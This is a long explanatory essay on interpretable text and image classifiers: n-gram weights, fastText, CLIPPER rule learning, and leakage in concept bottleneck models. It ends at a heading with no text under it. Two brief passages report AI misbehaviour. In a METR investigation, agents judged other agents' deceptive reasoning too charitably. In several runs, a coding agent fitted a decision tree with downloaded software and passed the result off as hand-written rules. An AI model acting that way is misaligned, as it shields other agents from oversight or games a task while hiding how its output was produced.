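Transparent models built on words and short phrases come within about a percentage point of neural networks' accuracy when sorting news articles by topic. But they make more than twice as many errors as neural networks when judging whether a sentence praises or criticises a film. The gap depends mostly on how far the answer can be determined from vocabulary alone.

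### The scores of two short reviews

An n-gram classifier is a linear model, $s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, in which $x_j$ is the number of times n-gram $j$ occurs in the text. Suppose a model of restaurant reviews has $b = 0$ and only four non-zero weights: 1.5 for "good", 1 for "friendly", −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "bad". It classifies a review as positive if the score is above zero.

"Good food and friendly staff" scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is correctly positive. "The food was not good" scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the model classifies a complaint as praise. Lowering the weight of "not" to −2 would correct this, but it would also lower the score of "not bad" from −2 to −3.5, although "not bad" is mild praise. To get both phrases right, the weight of "not" would have to be both below −1.5 and above 1.5.

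Giving the 2-gram its own weight solves the problem. If "not good" has a weight of −3, the second review scores 1 − 3 = −2. If "not bad" has a weight of 3, that phrase scores −2 + 3 = 1. Anyone can understand why these two entries are in the model and search a review for them.

The entries overlap, however. A review that contains "not good" also contains "not" and "good", so the phrase adds −2 to the score in total, not the −3 printed beside it. Someone who looks up only "good" will find 1.5 and misjudge the word's effect in this review. "Not very good" still scores 1, because its 2-grams are "not very" and "very good", and fixing that requires a 3-gram.

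### A hundred million possible phrases

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million 2-grams and a trillion 3-grams. Most never occur, and developers usually drop those that occur only a few times, but thousands of weights often remain. In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable because each entry has a meaning, but nobody could simulate it in full or tell from the list of weights alone how it treats texts in general.

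A single prediction is much easier to follow, because only the n-grams in that text affect it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They took 1,400 British parliamentary statements from 2014 to 2020, had a language model summarise each one, and had the same model or another write a new statement from the summary. They did the same with Swedish motions. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the human paragraphs from the generated ones.

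Each weight starts at

$$w_i = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{c_1 + c_0},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the numbers of times the n-gram occurs in generated and in human text. A word with 30 occurrences in generated text and 10 in human text starts at 20/40 = 0.5, and training then adjusts it. The researchers tried n-grams of up to three words, but the best settings in both languages stopped at two. The English model kept only n-grams that occur at least 30 times. It classified 95.0% of test paragraphs correctly, and the Swedish model 97.2%.

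A generated 42-word paragraph about the government's work with its partners abroad scored 13.6, and any score of zero or more counts as generated. A paragraph of that length has at most 42 single words and 41 2-grams, so the complete calculation is a sum of at most 83 terms plus the constant. That is far more than the five lines of CHADS2, but a patient reader could check it. Suvanto and colleagues print the paragraph with every word and word pair shaded by its weight, and the shading represents the calculation exactly.

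They then replaced "United Kingdom" in the paragraph with "UK", which human writers in the data prefer, and the score fell to 8.8. Even this small edit changes up to eight terms, because it removes two words and three 2-grams and adds one word and two 2-grams. Seven such replacements together lowered the score to 2.94, which still counts as generated. The score fell just below zero, to about −0.3, only after they asked the language model Gemini to make the text sound more human, which also changed the paragraph's structure and made it much shorter.

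Suvanto and colleagues warn against reducing such a model to a few words. "Constructive" counts strongly towards generated text, but it also appears in a human paragraph that the model scored at −11.8. They chose a transparent model because a false accusation can damage a reputation. A politician who has always written "United Kingdom" in full can see from the weights that the phrase counts towards generated text, and can object that spelling out a country's name isn't evidence of chatbot use.

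### fastText and its shared slots

fastText, a free text classifier from Facebook's research laboratory that developers of language models also use to filter training data, looks at first like a small neural network. It stores a vector for every n-gram. To classify a text it averages the vectors of the n-grams in it and passes the average to a linear layer. If $v_j$ is the vector of n-gram $j$, $a_c$ the vector of class $c$, and $N$ the number of n-grams in the text, the score of the class is

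$$s_c = a_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j v_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,(a_c \cdot v_j).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model over n-grams, where $a_c \cdot v_j$ is the weight of n-gram $j$ for class $c$.

Suppose the vector of the class "positive" is (1, 0.5), and those of "good", "not" and "not good" are (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (−4, −2). Their dot products with the class vector are 2, −1 and −5, so the text "not good" scores (2 − 1 − 5)/3, or about −1.33. Averaging the three vectors first gives about (−1.33, 0), whose dot product with the class vector is the same. Anyone with the trained model can compute all the products once and print them as a table of weights. Dividing by $N$ only makes each n-gram count for less in a longer text.

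This works because there is no non-linear step between the average and the score. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review that now covers work up to May 2026, also describes deep averaging networks, which insert one to six non-linear layers there. In such a network, the effect of "good" depends on the rest of the text, so no table of weights can reproduce the model.

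The table for fastText has a different weakness, which is that unrelated phrases can share a weight. Storing a vector for every 2-gram would take too much memory, so fastText uses a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each n-gram of two or more words to one of a limited number of slots. All n-grams in a slot share one vector and therefore one weight. If the training texts contain a million different 2-grams and there are two million slots, about 39% of the 2-grams share a slot with at least one other. "Not good" might share a slot with "window seat", and a reader who looked up "window seat" would then find a strongly negative weight that came from "not good".

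Because the formula is fixed, someone could list which phrases from the training texts share a slot. But the slot's weight would still mix the evidence for all of them, so a shared slot does not stand for the same thing in every text. Single words have their own entries, and using more slots makes collisions rarer.

### News topics and film reviews

Scherp and colleagues checked whether published results used comparable data and test procedures, and added their own experiments. The table shows the share of test texts that each model classified correctly. The first two columns of results show linear support vector machines, which have the same form as the linear models above but use a different training penalty. DeBERTa is a neural language model that the researchers trained further on each task.

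| Dataset | Linear, single words | Linear, 3-grams | fastText | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 groups | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 87.6% |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 67.4% | 69.3% | 57.7% | 75.9% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 76.4% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 90.0% |

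The linear models multiply each word's count by a factor that is larger for words found in few texts, a scheme called TF-IDF. Since a word's factor is the same in every text, it can be multiplied into the word's weight, and the model stays linear.

On the eight news topics, the single-word model made about 55 errors on 2,189 test articles and DeBERTa made about 37. On the film reviews, the better linear model misclassified 22.6% of sentences and DeBERTa misclassified 10.0%. An article about grain exports nearly always contains words such as "wheat" and "tonnes", which seldom appear in an article about interest rates. A reviewer can praise a film with "not a dull moment" or condemn it with "a great way to waste two hours", and most of the words in these phrases could appear in either a positive or a negative review.

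GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, did well below the word counts on the news articles but well above them on the film reviews. Given only 16 examples per class in its prompt and no further training, it classified 91.6% of the articles and about 89% of the reviews correctly. The model is several generations old, so these figures are better evidence about the two tasks than about what language models can do now.

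Longer phrases fixed the restaurant review, but they raised accuracy by only one point on film reviews and two on medical abstracts, and slightly lowered it on the Reuters articles. This is probably because a model can learn a weight for "not good" only if the phrase appears often enough in the training data. The film dataset has 7,108 training sentences averaging 25 words, and most phrases appear in it at most once.

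Length also matters, because Reuters articles in the eight-topic set average 119 words, enough for the other words to easily outweigh a few misleading ones. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear models still trail by more than six points on the medical abstracts, which average 285 words. Many of the 23 disease categories presumably share vocabulary, and there are only 3,357 abstracts to learn from.

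Differences of a point or two are weak evidence in these comparisons. Scherp and colleagues found that published accuracies for BERT, a widely used neural language model, differ by up to 13 points on the same data, which they attribute largely to training settings. They also complain that recent papers often omit linear models or tune them poorly. On four of the five datasets, logistic regression on word counts beat TextGCN, a much more elaborate network that links words and documents in a graph.

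### A Polish safety filter on new data

All these models were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, also measured how results change when the test texts differ from the training texts. They built a filter based on a neural language model with 124 million parameters, which flags Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm, and compared it with logistic regression over n-grams.

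On data like the training set, the linear model reached an average F1 of 0.868 across the five categories, and the network reached 0.911. Both scores fell by nearly half on a separate set of 520 adversarial prompts, to 0.462 for the linear model and 0.496 for the network, and the gap between them stayed small. Most of these prompts were commands such as "write how to...", whereas most of the training texts were statements.

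The second comparison is shaky because about 97% of the adversarial prompts concern crime and the test data contain only four vulgar ones, so a handful of decisions can shift the average noticeably. Counting all decisions equally, regardless of category, widens the gap to 0.642 against 0.778, but a program that flagged every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 by that measure.

The network's result also depended heavily on its thresholds, the levels above which it flags an input. Górski and colleagues had set them on ordinary text. When they tuned them on a third of the adversarial prompts instead, the network scored about 0.70 on the rest. They don't report a comparable figure for the linear model, so the gap of 0.034 may understate how much more the network had learned. They have better support for their conclusion that, on familiar data, the task is largely lexical and a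 model that trains in seconds can do most of it.

That linear model is harder to read than one over words alone because, besides single words and 2-grams, it uses every run of three to five characters. These runs probably help with Polish endings and deliberate misspellings, but, like many tokens, a run such as "arko", from *narkotyki* (drugs), has no meaning of its own.

### Sentences that avoid the telling words

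Word counts do much worse when the writer avoids the obvious vocabulary. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) uses 636 short sentences sorted into seven levels, from collapse and despair up to clarity and a sense of unity. The sentences use few explicit emotion words. The word "light" appears both in a sentence at the lowest level, which compares a feeling to standing in a tunnel with no light at either end, and in one at the second-highest, which compares comprehension to a light turning on in the mind.

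Zhao trained a logistic regression to predict the level from two inputs. It was right 47.3% of the time with TF-IDF scores of single words and 2-grams, and 72.9% of the time with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes for whole sentences. The label predictor was equally simple in both cases, so the difference came from the encoder.

Part of that difference comes from prior training rather than word order or context. Each training run used about 500 sentences, and the word model had no information about words missing from them. The embedding network had already learned from a huge amount of other text that "hopeless" resembles "despairing". With far more labelled sentences, the word model would probably narrow the gap, but it would still have trouble with the tunnel and the lamp.

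Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, tested models on a task from public administration: sorting 378 public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 topics, with half the comments used for training. The most accurate model was again a simple label predictor over neural features, in this case a linear model over sentence embeddings. A linear model over runs of two or three characters used the least energy and was more accurate than several language models from 2024 and 2025. But the language models were given only instructions and a list of topics, with no labelled comments, so the results reflect the value of 189 labelled examples as much as that of the models.

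If no single word favours either label, as in a competency problem, word weights are useless. News topics are close to the opposite extreme, with the film reviews and Zhao's sentences in between. Training a linear n-gram model takes very little compute, so researchers can easily measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose on a new task.

### Rules that a language model writes

Zhao's best model has to run a neural network for every prediction. A classifier can also use a language model's information about words only during training. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a method in which a language model writes short rules as program code. The finished classifier consists of those rules, each with a weight, and makes predictions without running a language model.

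CLIPPER is a modified version of SLIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1999. Both build a classifier in rounds. Every training example carries a weight, and examples that the rules so far get wrong carry more. In SLIPPER, an algorithm searches for a combination of conditions that picks out mainly positive examples. In CLIPPER, a language model sees up to 100 examples and proposes a rule. The program then tests that rule on all the training data. If $p$ is the total weight of the positive examples the rule covers and $q$ that of the negative ones, the rule's own weight is, apart from a small correction that prevents division by zero,

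$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

Suppose a rule for spam fires when a message contains both "free" and "claim", and the spam it covers holds 20% of the total weight while the ordinary messages it covers hold 5%. Then $\alpha$ is half the logarithm of 4, or 0.69. The program halves the weight of the covered spam and doubles that of the covered ordinary messages, so each group holds 10% before the program rescales all the weights. The same rule would get an $\alpha$ of zero in the next round, so the language model has to propose a different one. The program rejects any proposed rule that separates the classes no better than changing the default answer would.

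The final score is the default plus the weights of all the rules that fire. This is again a sparse linear model, but its inputs are rules instead of single words.

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on spam in text messages and YouTube comments, and on positive and negative sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews. In one version, the rules could test only whether particular words occur, as in SLIPPER. With 750 training examples, this version's average error over the five datasets was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, which could search all 750 examples at once. With 50 examples, CLIPPER's error was 29.3% and SLIPPER's was 34.2%. In a second version, the language model could write patterns that match phrases or word endings in the raw text, and the error with 750 examples fell to 14.8%.

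One bad result accounts for much of SLIPPER's high average error. On the YouTube comments, its error with 750 examples was 34.0%, worse than with 200, while a conventional decision-tree method's was 6.6%. If SLIPPER had matched the tree there, its average would have been about 20.6%, and its gap to CLIPPER would have shrunk by more than half. The tree method, the best conventional one overall, averaged 21.3%. CLIPPER therefore beats the older methods on these datasets, but by closer to five points than ten.

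The five datasets are also old and public, so the language model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added 1,138 abstracts of economics papers, labeled by whether the paper uses machine learning. These labels were published after the model's training ended. With 100 examples and word rules, CLIPPER had an error of 9.7% and SLIPPER 14.0%. With 750, SLIPPER did slightly better, at 8.4% to CLIPPER's 9.0%. Patterns over the raw text still did best, at 6.9%. Knowledge of language seems to help most when there are few examples, because with enough of them an ordinary search can find the predictive words by itself.

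An experiment on tables supports the idea that CLIPPER draws on such knowledge. The researchers replaced all the names of columns, categories and classes with codes such as a01 and v2, and left the numbers unchanged. Average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, although it fell on two of them. On the COMPAS data, error rose from 33.5% to 36.0%. A column name like V17 therefore makes it harder for a language model to write accurate rules, as well as for a defendant to dispute them.

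### Transparent rules from an opaque source

The opaque model affects the finished classifier differently depending on the method. Aug-imodels (Singh et al., 2023) includes a linear version and a tree version. In the linear version, a language model turns each n-gram into a vector, separately from the rest of the text, and training finds one set of weights for all the vectors. Multiplying an n-gram's vector by these weights gives a single number, as in fastText. A table can store these numbers, so the language model need not run later. Similar phrases get similar vectors, so even a phrase that was rare in training can get a sensible number. In the tree version, the language model suggests phrases similar to a key phrase, and a branch of the tree tests for any of them.

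Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, use a language model to write practice texts. The model divides each label into likely reasons, such as "positive because of the plot", then writes examples of each. A rule learner works out which words go with which reason, and a second learner trains on real texts with these words as extra clues. One rule links "championship" and "rain" to sports news about the weather. Each rule is easy to read, but the first learner alone has 150 for every reason, so the rules are hard to understand as a whole, like a long list of n-gram weights.

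In all three methods, a person can check the finished inputs without the language model. Rules over words meet the working definition regardless of where they come from, because anyone can check whether a message contains "free". Anyone with the training data can also recalculate the weight of a CLIPPER rule from the examples it covers. But in Aug-imodels, the weight of a rare phrase comes mainly from its vector, so a reader can see the number but can't trace it back to examples.

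This separation between proposing and deciding is useful in practice. Kumar and colleagues point to an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, into a hacking incident that involved AI agents. The investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting messages. They had also observed during the investigation that agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviour too charitably. Anyone who reads a pattern can see if it leaves out an incriminating word, whereas an overly charitable judgement about a single message is hard to spot.

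Readers have to read the code itself. For one task, CLIPPER extracted facts from medical notes, and one of its rules records a patient as female if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". A doctor would see at once that this rule can fail, because a note about a man might mention a woman. But more complex rules take longer to check. When the language model could write any Python function, the complete set of rules for one fact, such as a patient's weight, had a median length of about 80 lines.

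The language model's comments can describe more than the code tests. One rule for predicting a high income tested for married executives who worked at least 40 hours a week. Its comment listed the same conditions but also described these people as "highly committed", an interpretation of their hours that the rule doesn't check. The program rejected this rule because changing the default answer did at least as well by the program's measure, even though the rule covered more than twice as much weight among high earners as among everyone else.

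Readers can judge every word in a CLIPPER rule but cannot see which words the language model discarded during its search. CORELS comes with a proof that no other rule list does better on its training data by the measure it uses. CLIPPER has no such guarantee, and because language models generate text partly at random, a second run on the same examples can produce different rules.

Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general coding agents, expecting them to study the examples and write rules. In 10 of 24 runs, a model called Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, instead downloaded standard machine-learning software. In at least one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the result out as if-then rules. When the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. They had found the shortcut in the run logs, and noted that "readable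 rules alone do not reveal how they were found". The copied rules are as easy to check as any others, so the shortcut makes no difference to a person who wants to dispute a prediction.

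## Experiments on learned concepts with human names

Rules over words use a vocabulary that readers already know, and people can supply one for photographs, which don't come with their own. Birdwatchers describe a bird by the colour of its wings or the shape of its bill, and a neural network can learn to predict these properties from the pixels. A linear model can then predict the species from those properties, much as a stroke score estimates risk from a patient's conditions.

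In experiments, such networks predict most of the named properties accurately. But their scores for these properties usually also contain other information, and the part of the model that predicts the species uses it.

### From pixels to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its name. It is an encoder $g$ followed by a label predictor $f$, with named concepts as the features between them:

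$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the list of concept scores for the picture $x$, and $\hat y$ is the answer. The label predictor never receives the picture itself.

The researchers used the same collection of bird photographs as the ProtoPNet experiments, with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wings". The label predictor was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores plus a constant. The concept labels for single photographs were unreliable, so they gave every photograph of a species the majority label for that species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them received it.

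They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the label predictor learns separately from the true concept values. The researchers connect the two only afterwards.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the species loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the concept losses. A small $\lambda$ lets the encoder adjust its concept scores to help identify the species.

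| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network learned to classify species without any concepts. To measure its concept error, the researchers later trained linear classifiers on its internal activity. The joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network's accuracy on species.

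A second task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The concept models were at least as accurate as the standard network, and the sequential model matched the network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data.

Concepts also made the bird models less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model 48.2%. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as "black wings", so the background predicts a concept less reliably than it predicts a species.

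### Correcting a concept by hand

If the model gives "black wings" a low score but a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, she can correct the score and rerun the label predictor. This correction is called an intervention, and it is similar to Daniel's lawyer removing another man's offence from the record.

Koh and colleagues simulated a person's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird models also became substantially more accurate, but only after several corrections. These results assume that the person never misjudges a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

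The independent models benefited most from corrections because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor works on unbounded scores, so it isn't obvious which scores mean "yes" and "no". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". One joint x-ray model, trained with a very small $\lambda$, became slightly less accurate when they replaced its scores with the true values. Its label predictor had evidently learned to use the scores as something other than concept measurements.

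### A score that identifies the species

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has to tell crows from cormorants, which are equally common in its data. Both have black wings, so the true answer to "black wings" is always yes. The encoder gives every crow a score of 0.9 and every cormorant a score of 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5 and count as "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor computes

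$$s = 10\,\hat c - 7.5$$

and answers "crow" if $s$ is positive. Crows get 1.5 and cormorants −1.5, so the model names every bird correctly from a property that both species share. Someone who read the formula would conclude, wrongly, that black wings are evidence for a crow.

Now suppose a birdwatcher sees that a cormorant's wings are certainly black and raises the score for black wings from 0.6 to 1. The sum becomes 2.5, and the prediction changes from the correct answer to "crow", even though her correction was accurate.

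This extra information is called leakage. Its definition uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if $A$ reveals nothing about $B$, and one bit if $A$ settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage between concepts from leakage about the task:

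$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ is its score, $C_j$ is the true value of another concept, and $Y$ is the label. In the example, the true wing colour carries zero bits about the species and the score carries one, so the second inequality holds. Cormorants have a hooked bill and crows do not, so the score for "black wings" also carries one bit about "hooked bill". The true wing colour carries none, so the first inequality holds too.

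Rounding both scores to 1 would remove the leakage here. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Models were highly accurate with graded scores, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded scores, as it should.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition. But rounding doesn't prevent leakage if the encoder's mistakes depend on the species. If cormorants scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, the rounded values would be "yes" for crows and "no" for cormorants, and still carry one bit about the species.

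### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training x-ray models on one concept at a time. The grade can't be predicted well from one true concept value, so a model that uses only that value should be inaccurate. The table compares the typical error in the grade, averaged over the ten single-concept models, with the error when all ten concepts are used together.

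| Input to the label predictor | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With joint training, one score was nearly as useful as ten, and far more useful than a perfect measurement of the concept would have been. The encoder had learned to put information about the grade into whichever score was available.

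Margeloiu and colleagues found no such problem with the other two training methods and suggested that only independent training might work as intended. But the sequential models did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, which is what a little leakage would produce.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage in sequential training can be large. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always no and could not help distinguish odd from even. They trained the encoder without reference to the task, yet a label predictor that received only the encoder's two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

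This happens because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "4" score also partly sorts the other digits by shape. The score correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the digit pictures vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a model's score for "increased tremors" could be a good predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

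They also tested whether an unnamed unit would capture the extra information and keep it out of the named scores. In artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the label was positive if at least two were true. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but a jointly trained model with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores must have contained information about the third. When they added an unnamed unit, it did not reliably capture the third concept, and the named scores still contained extra information.

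### The colour of a hidden tail

A score for "tail colour" should depend on the tail. Researchers first tested this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and that the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the maps did not pick out distinct regions, whichever training method was used. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

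Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this more directly by blacking out parts of the bird and recording how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was completely covered. They conclude that the encoder infers the colour from the head or body.

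The bird dataset gives all birds of a species the same 112 labels, which encourages an encoder to infer concepts from the species. It can recognise the species from the head, for example, and fill in the tail colour without looking at the tail. An ornithologist could do this too, but she would not then cite the tail colour as her reason for naming the species. The model's explanation is circular because it uses the tail colour in this way, and high concept accuracy does not reveal the problem.

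Better labels can largely prevent concepts from drawing on the wrong parts of an image. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues made pictures of three playing cards, with a concept for each card and a poker hand as the label. When the cards appeared in many combinations, between 70% and 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts lay on the correct card. In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the two and the four of hearts always appeared together. Training therefore didn't require the encoder to tell them apart, and most of its concepts drew on the wrong regions. The encoder's concept accuracy was still 99.99%, slightly higher than in the other versions.

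Real datasets rarely have labels this good. Furby and colleagues trained models on chest x-rays using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and the models predicted the concepts with only 75% accuracy. Varied labels also don't fully prevent a concept's score from depending on other parts of the image. Raman and colleagues trained encoders on simple shapes that varied independently, and the encoders predicted every concept correctly. But the worst possible changes outside a shape's own region still moved its concept score by at least 0.4 on average.

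### Why training does not exclude other information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these failures to the training objective. It rewards the encoder if each internal value $z_j$ is enough to predict concept $j$, but does not penalise other information in $z_j$. A single real number can easily hold both, as the example of the crow and the cormorant shows.

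One experiment measured the excess information in a concept model's internal values, using computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The model had to name an object's shape, and its concepts covered other properties, such as size. Knowing its internal values also removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and wall, which were not among its concepts, and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the task. On bird photographs, a concept model trained on some of the attributes retained as much information about the others as a standard network did.

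Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty that pulls each internal value towards a fixed target, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The values for a crow and a cormorant with equally black wings would both be pulled towards 3, so the difference between those values would shrink. On the computer-drawn scenes, a strong penalty removed the unwanted information.

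Removing information outside the concepts also lowered task accuracy. The ordinary concept model always named the object's shape correctly, even though its concepts contained almost no information about shape, while the strictest minimal model was right only 30.1% of the time. On the birds, task accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy should not count against their model because it reflects less reliance on information outside the concepts. They also found that correcting many concepts could increase the error of ordinary concept models, while the minimal models generally improved.

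### Concepts written and scored by machines

Labelling thousands of photographs with 112 concepts is expensive, so later methods automate the labelling with other models. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model writes phrases describing each class, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scores each phrase against a picture. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the vectors.

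Some of the phrases make good concepts, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for a badger. Others describe things a photograph can't show, such as "heaviest living species of bovid" for a water buffalo. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives "spicy" and "loud" as further examples of non-visual concepts. CLIP returns a number for these phrases too, but nobody can check it against the picture. These concepts don't meet the working definition of a human-meaningful primitive, even though they have English names.

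In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) use an object detector to check whether concepts are visible in the images. A language model lists visible features for each class, and the detector tries to draw a box around each feature in the pictures of that class. The method drops any concept that the detector never finds with enough confidence. This links each label to a place in the image, but the detector checks each picture only for the features listed for its class. If "hooked bill" is listed for cormorants but not for gulls, every gull gets the label "no", whatever its bill looks like. The label then partly records the class, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found that leakage persists for this reason.

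Srivastava and colleagues also proved that concepts need no meaning at all for a model to be accurate. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best linear classifier uses their sum. Choose two "concepts" at random, say $a = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $b = 3z_1 - z_2$. Then

$$\tfrac{4}{7}a + \tfrac{1}{7}b = z_1 + z_2,$$

so a linear label predictor over $a$ and $b$ can reproduce the classifier exactly, whatever names they have. The general result covers $k$ random concepts and a network that describes pictures with $d$ numbers. The bound on the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1 - k/d$ and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as numbers.

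In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) classified photographs into 100 classes using random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and then using terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. Models with linear concept layers were more than 85% accurate with either list. Such a model multiplies the picture's features by one table of weights to get concept scores, then multiplies those scores by a second table to get the answer. The two tables can be multiplied into one that maps features directly to the answer, so the concepts need not constrain the model.

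When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step in the concept encoder, replacing relevant concepts with random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. They present this as a solution because the choice of concepts now matters. But the model was 85.5% accurate with relevant concepts, so it must still have been about 60% accurate with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. They acknowledge that their models need further tests for leakage.

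Srivastava and colleagues limit leakage by letting each decision use only a few concepts, for example five, because random concepts become useful only in large numbers. The limit helps when the encoder learns its concepts separately from the task. It would not have helped with the joint x-ray models, in which a single concept was enough for leakage.

In *Show and Tell* (2025), 25 participants rated how well a unit's name described the five pictures that activated it most strongly. The concept model's units received significantly better ratings than a standard network's units, which software had named afterwards. These ratings cover only the highest scores, so they can miss leakage carried by the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.9.

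*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an experiment that compared the concepts a classifier used with the true ones. A linear classifier trained on the true concepts agreed with them about 97% of the time, but agreement was very low, in some cases close to zero, for a classifier that used CLIP's scores.

### Concepts for text

The same design can address the main weakness of word weights. Given the review "The food was not good", a language model could answer no to "Does the reviewer praise the food?" A linear model over a dozen such answers would be as short as a stroke score and would handle negation without a separate entry for "not good". A reader could check each answer against the review.

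People can also propose the questions. Koh and colleagues cite a project by Cheng and Bernstein in which crowd workers suggested concepts for tasks such as telling honest reviews from deceptive ones.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that most concept bottleneck models have been built for images, so there is less evidence about leakage in text. Their theorem also applies to text because it concerns only the numbers in a network's internal description, whatever the input. A language model that answers only yes or no avoids the graded scores that separated the crow from the cormorant. But its answer about the food could still depend on the tone of the whole review, just as the bird model's judgement of tail colour depended on the head. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentences about food and checking whether the answer changes.

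### The case for leakage

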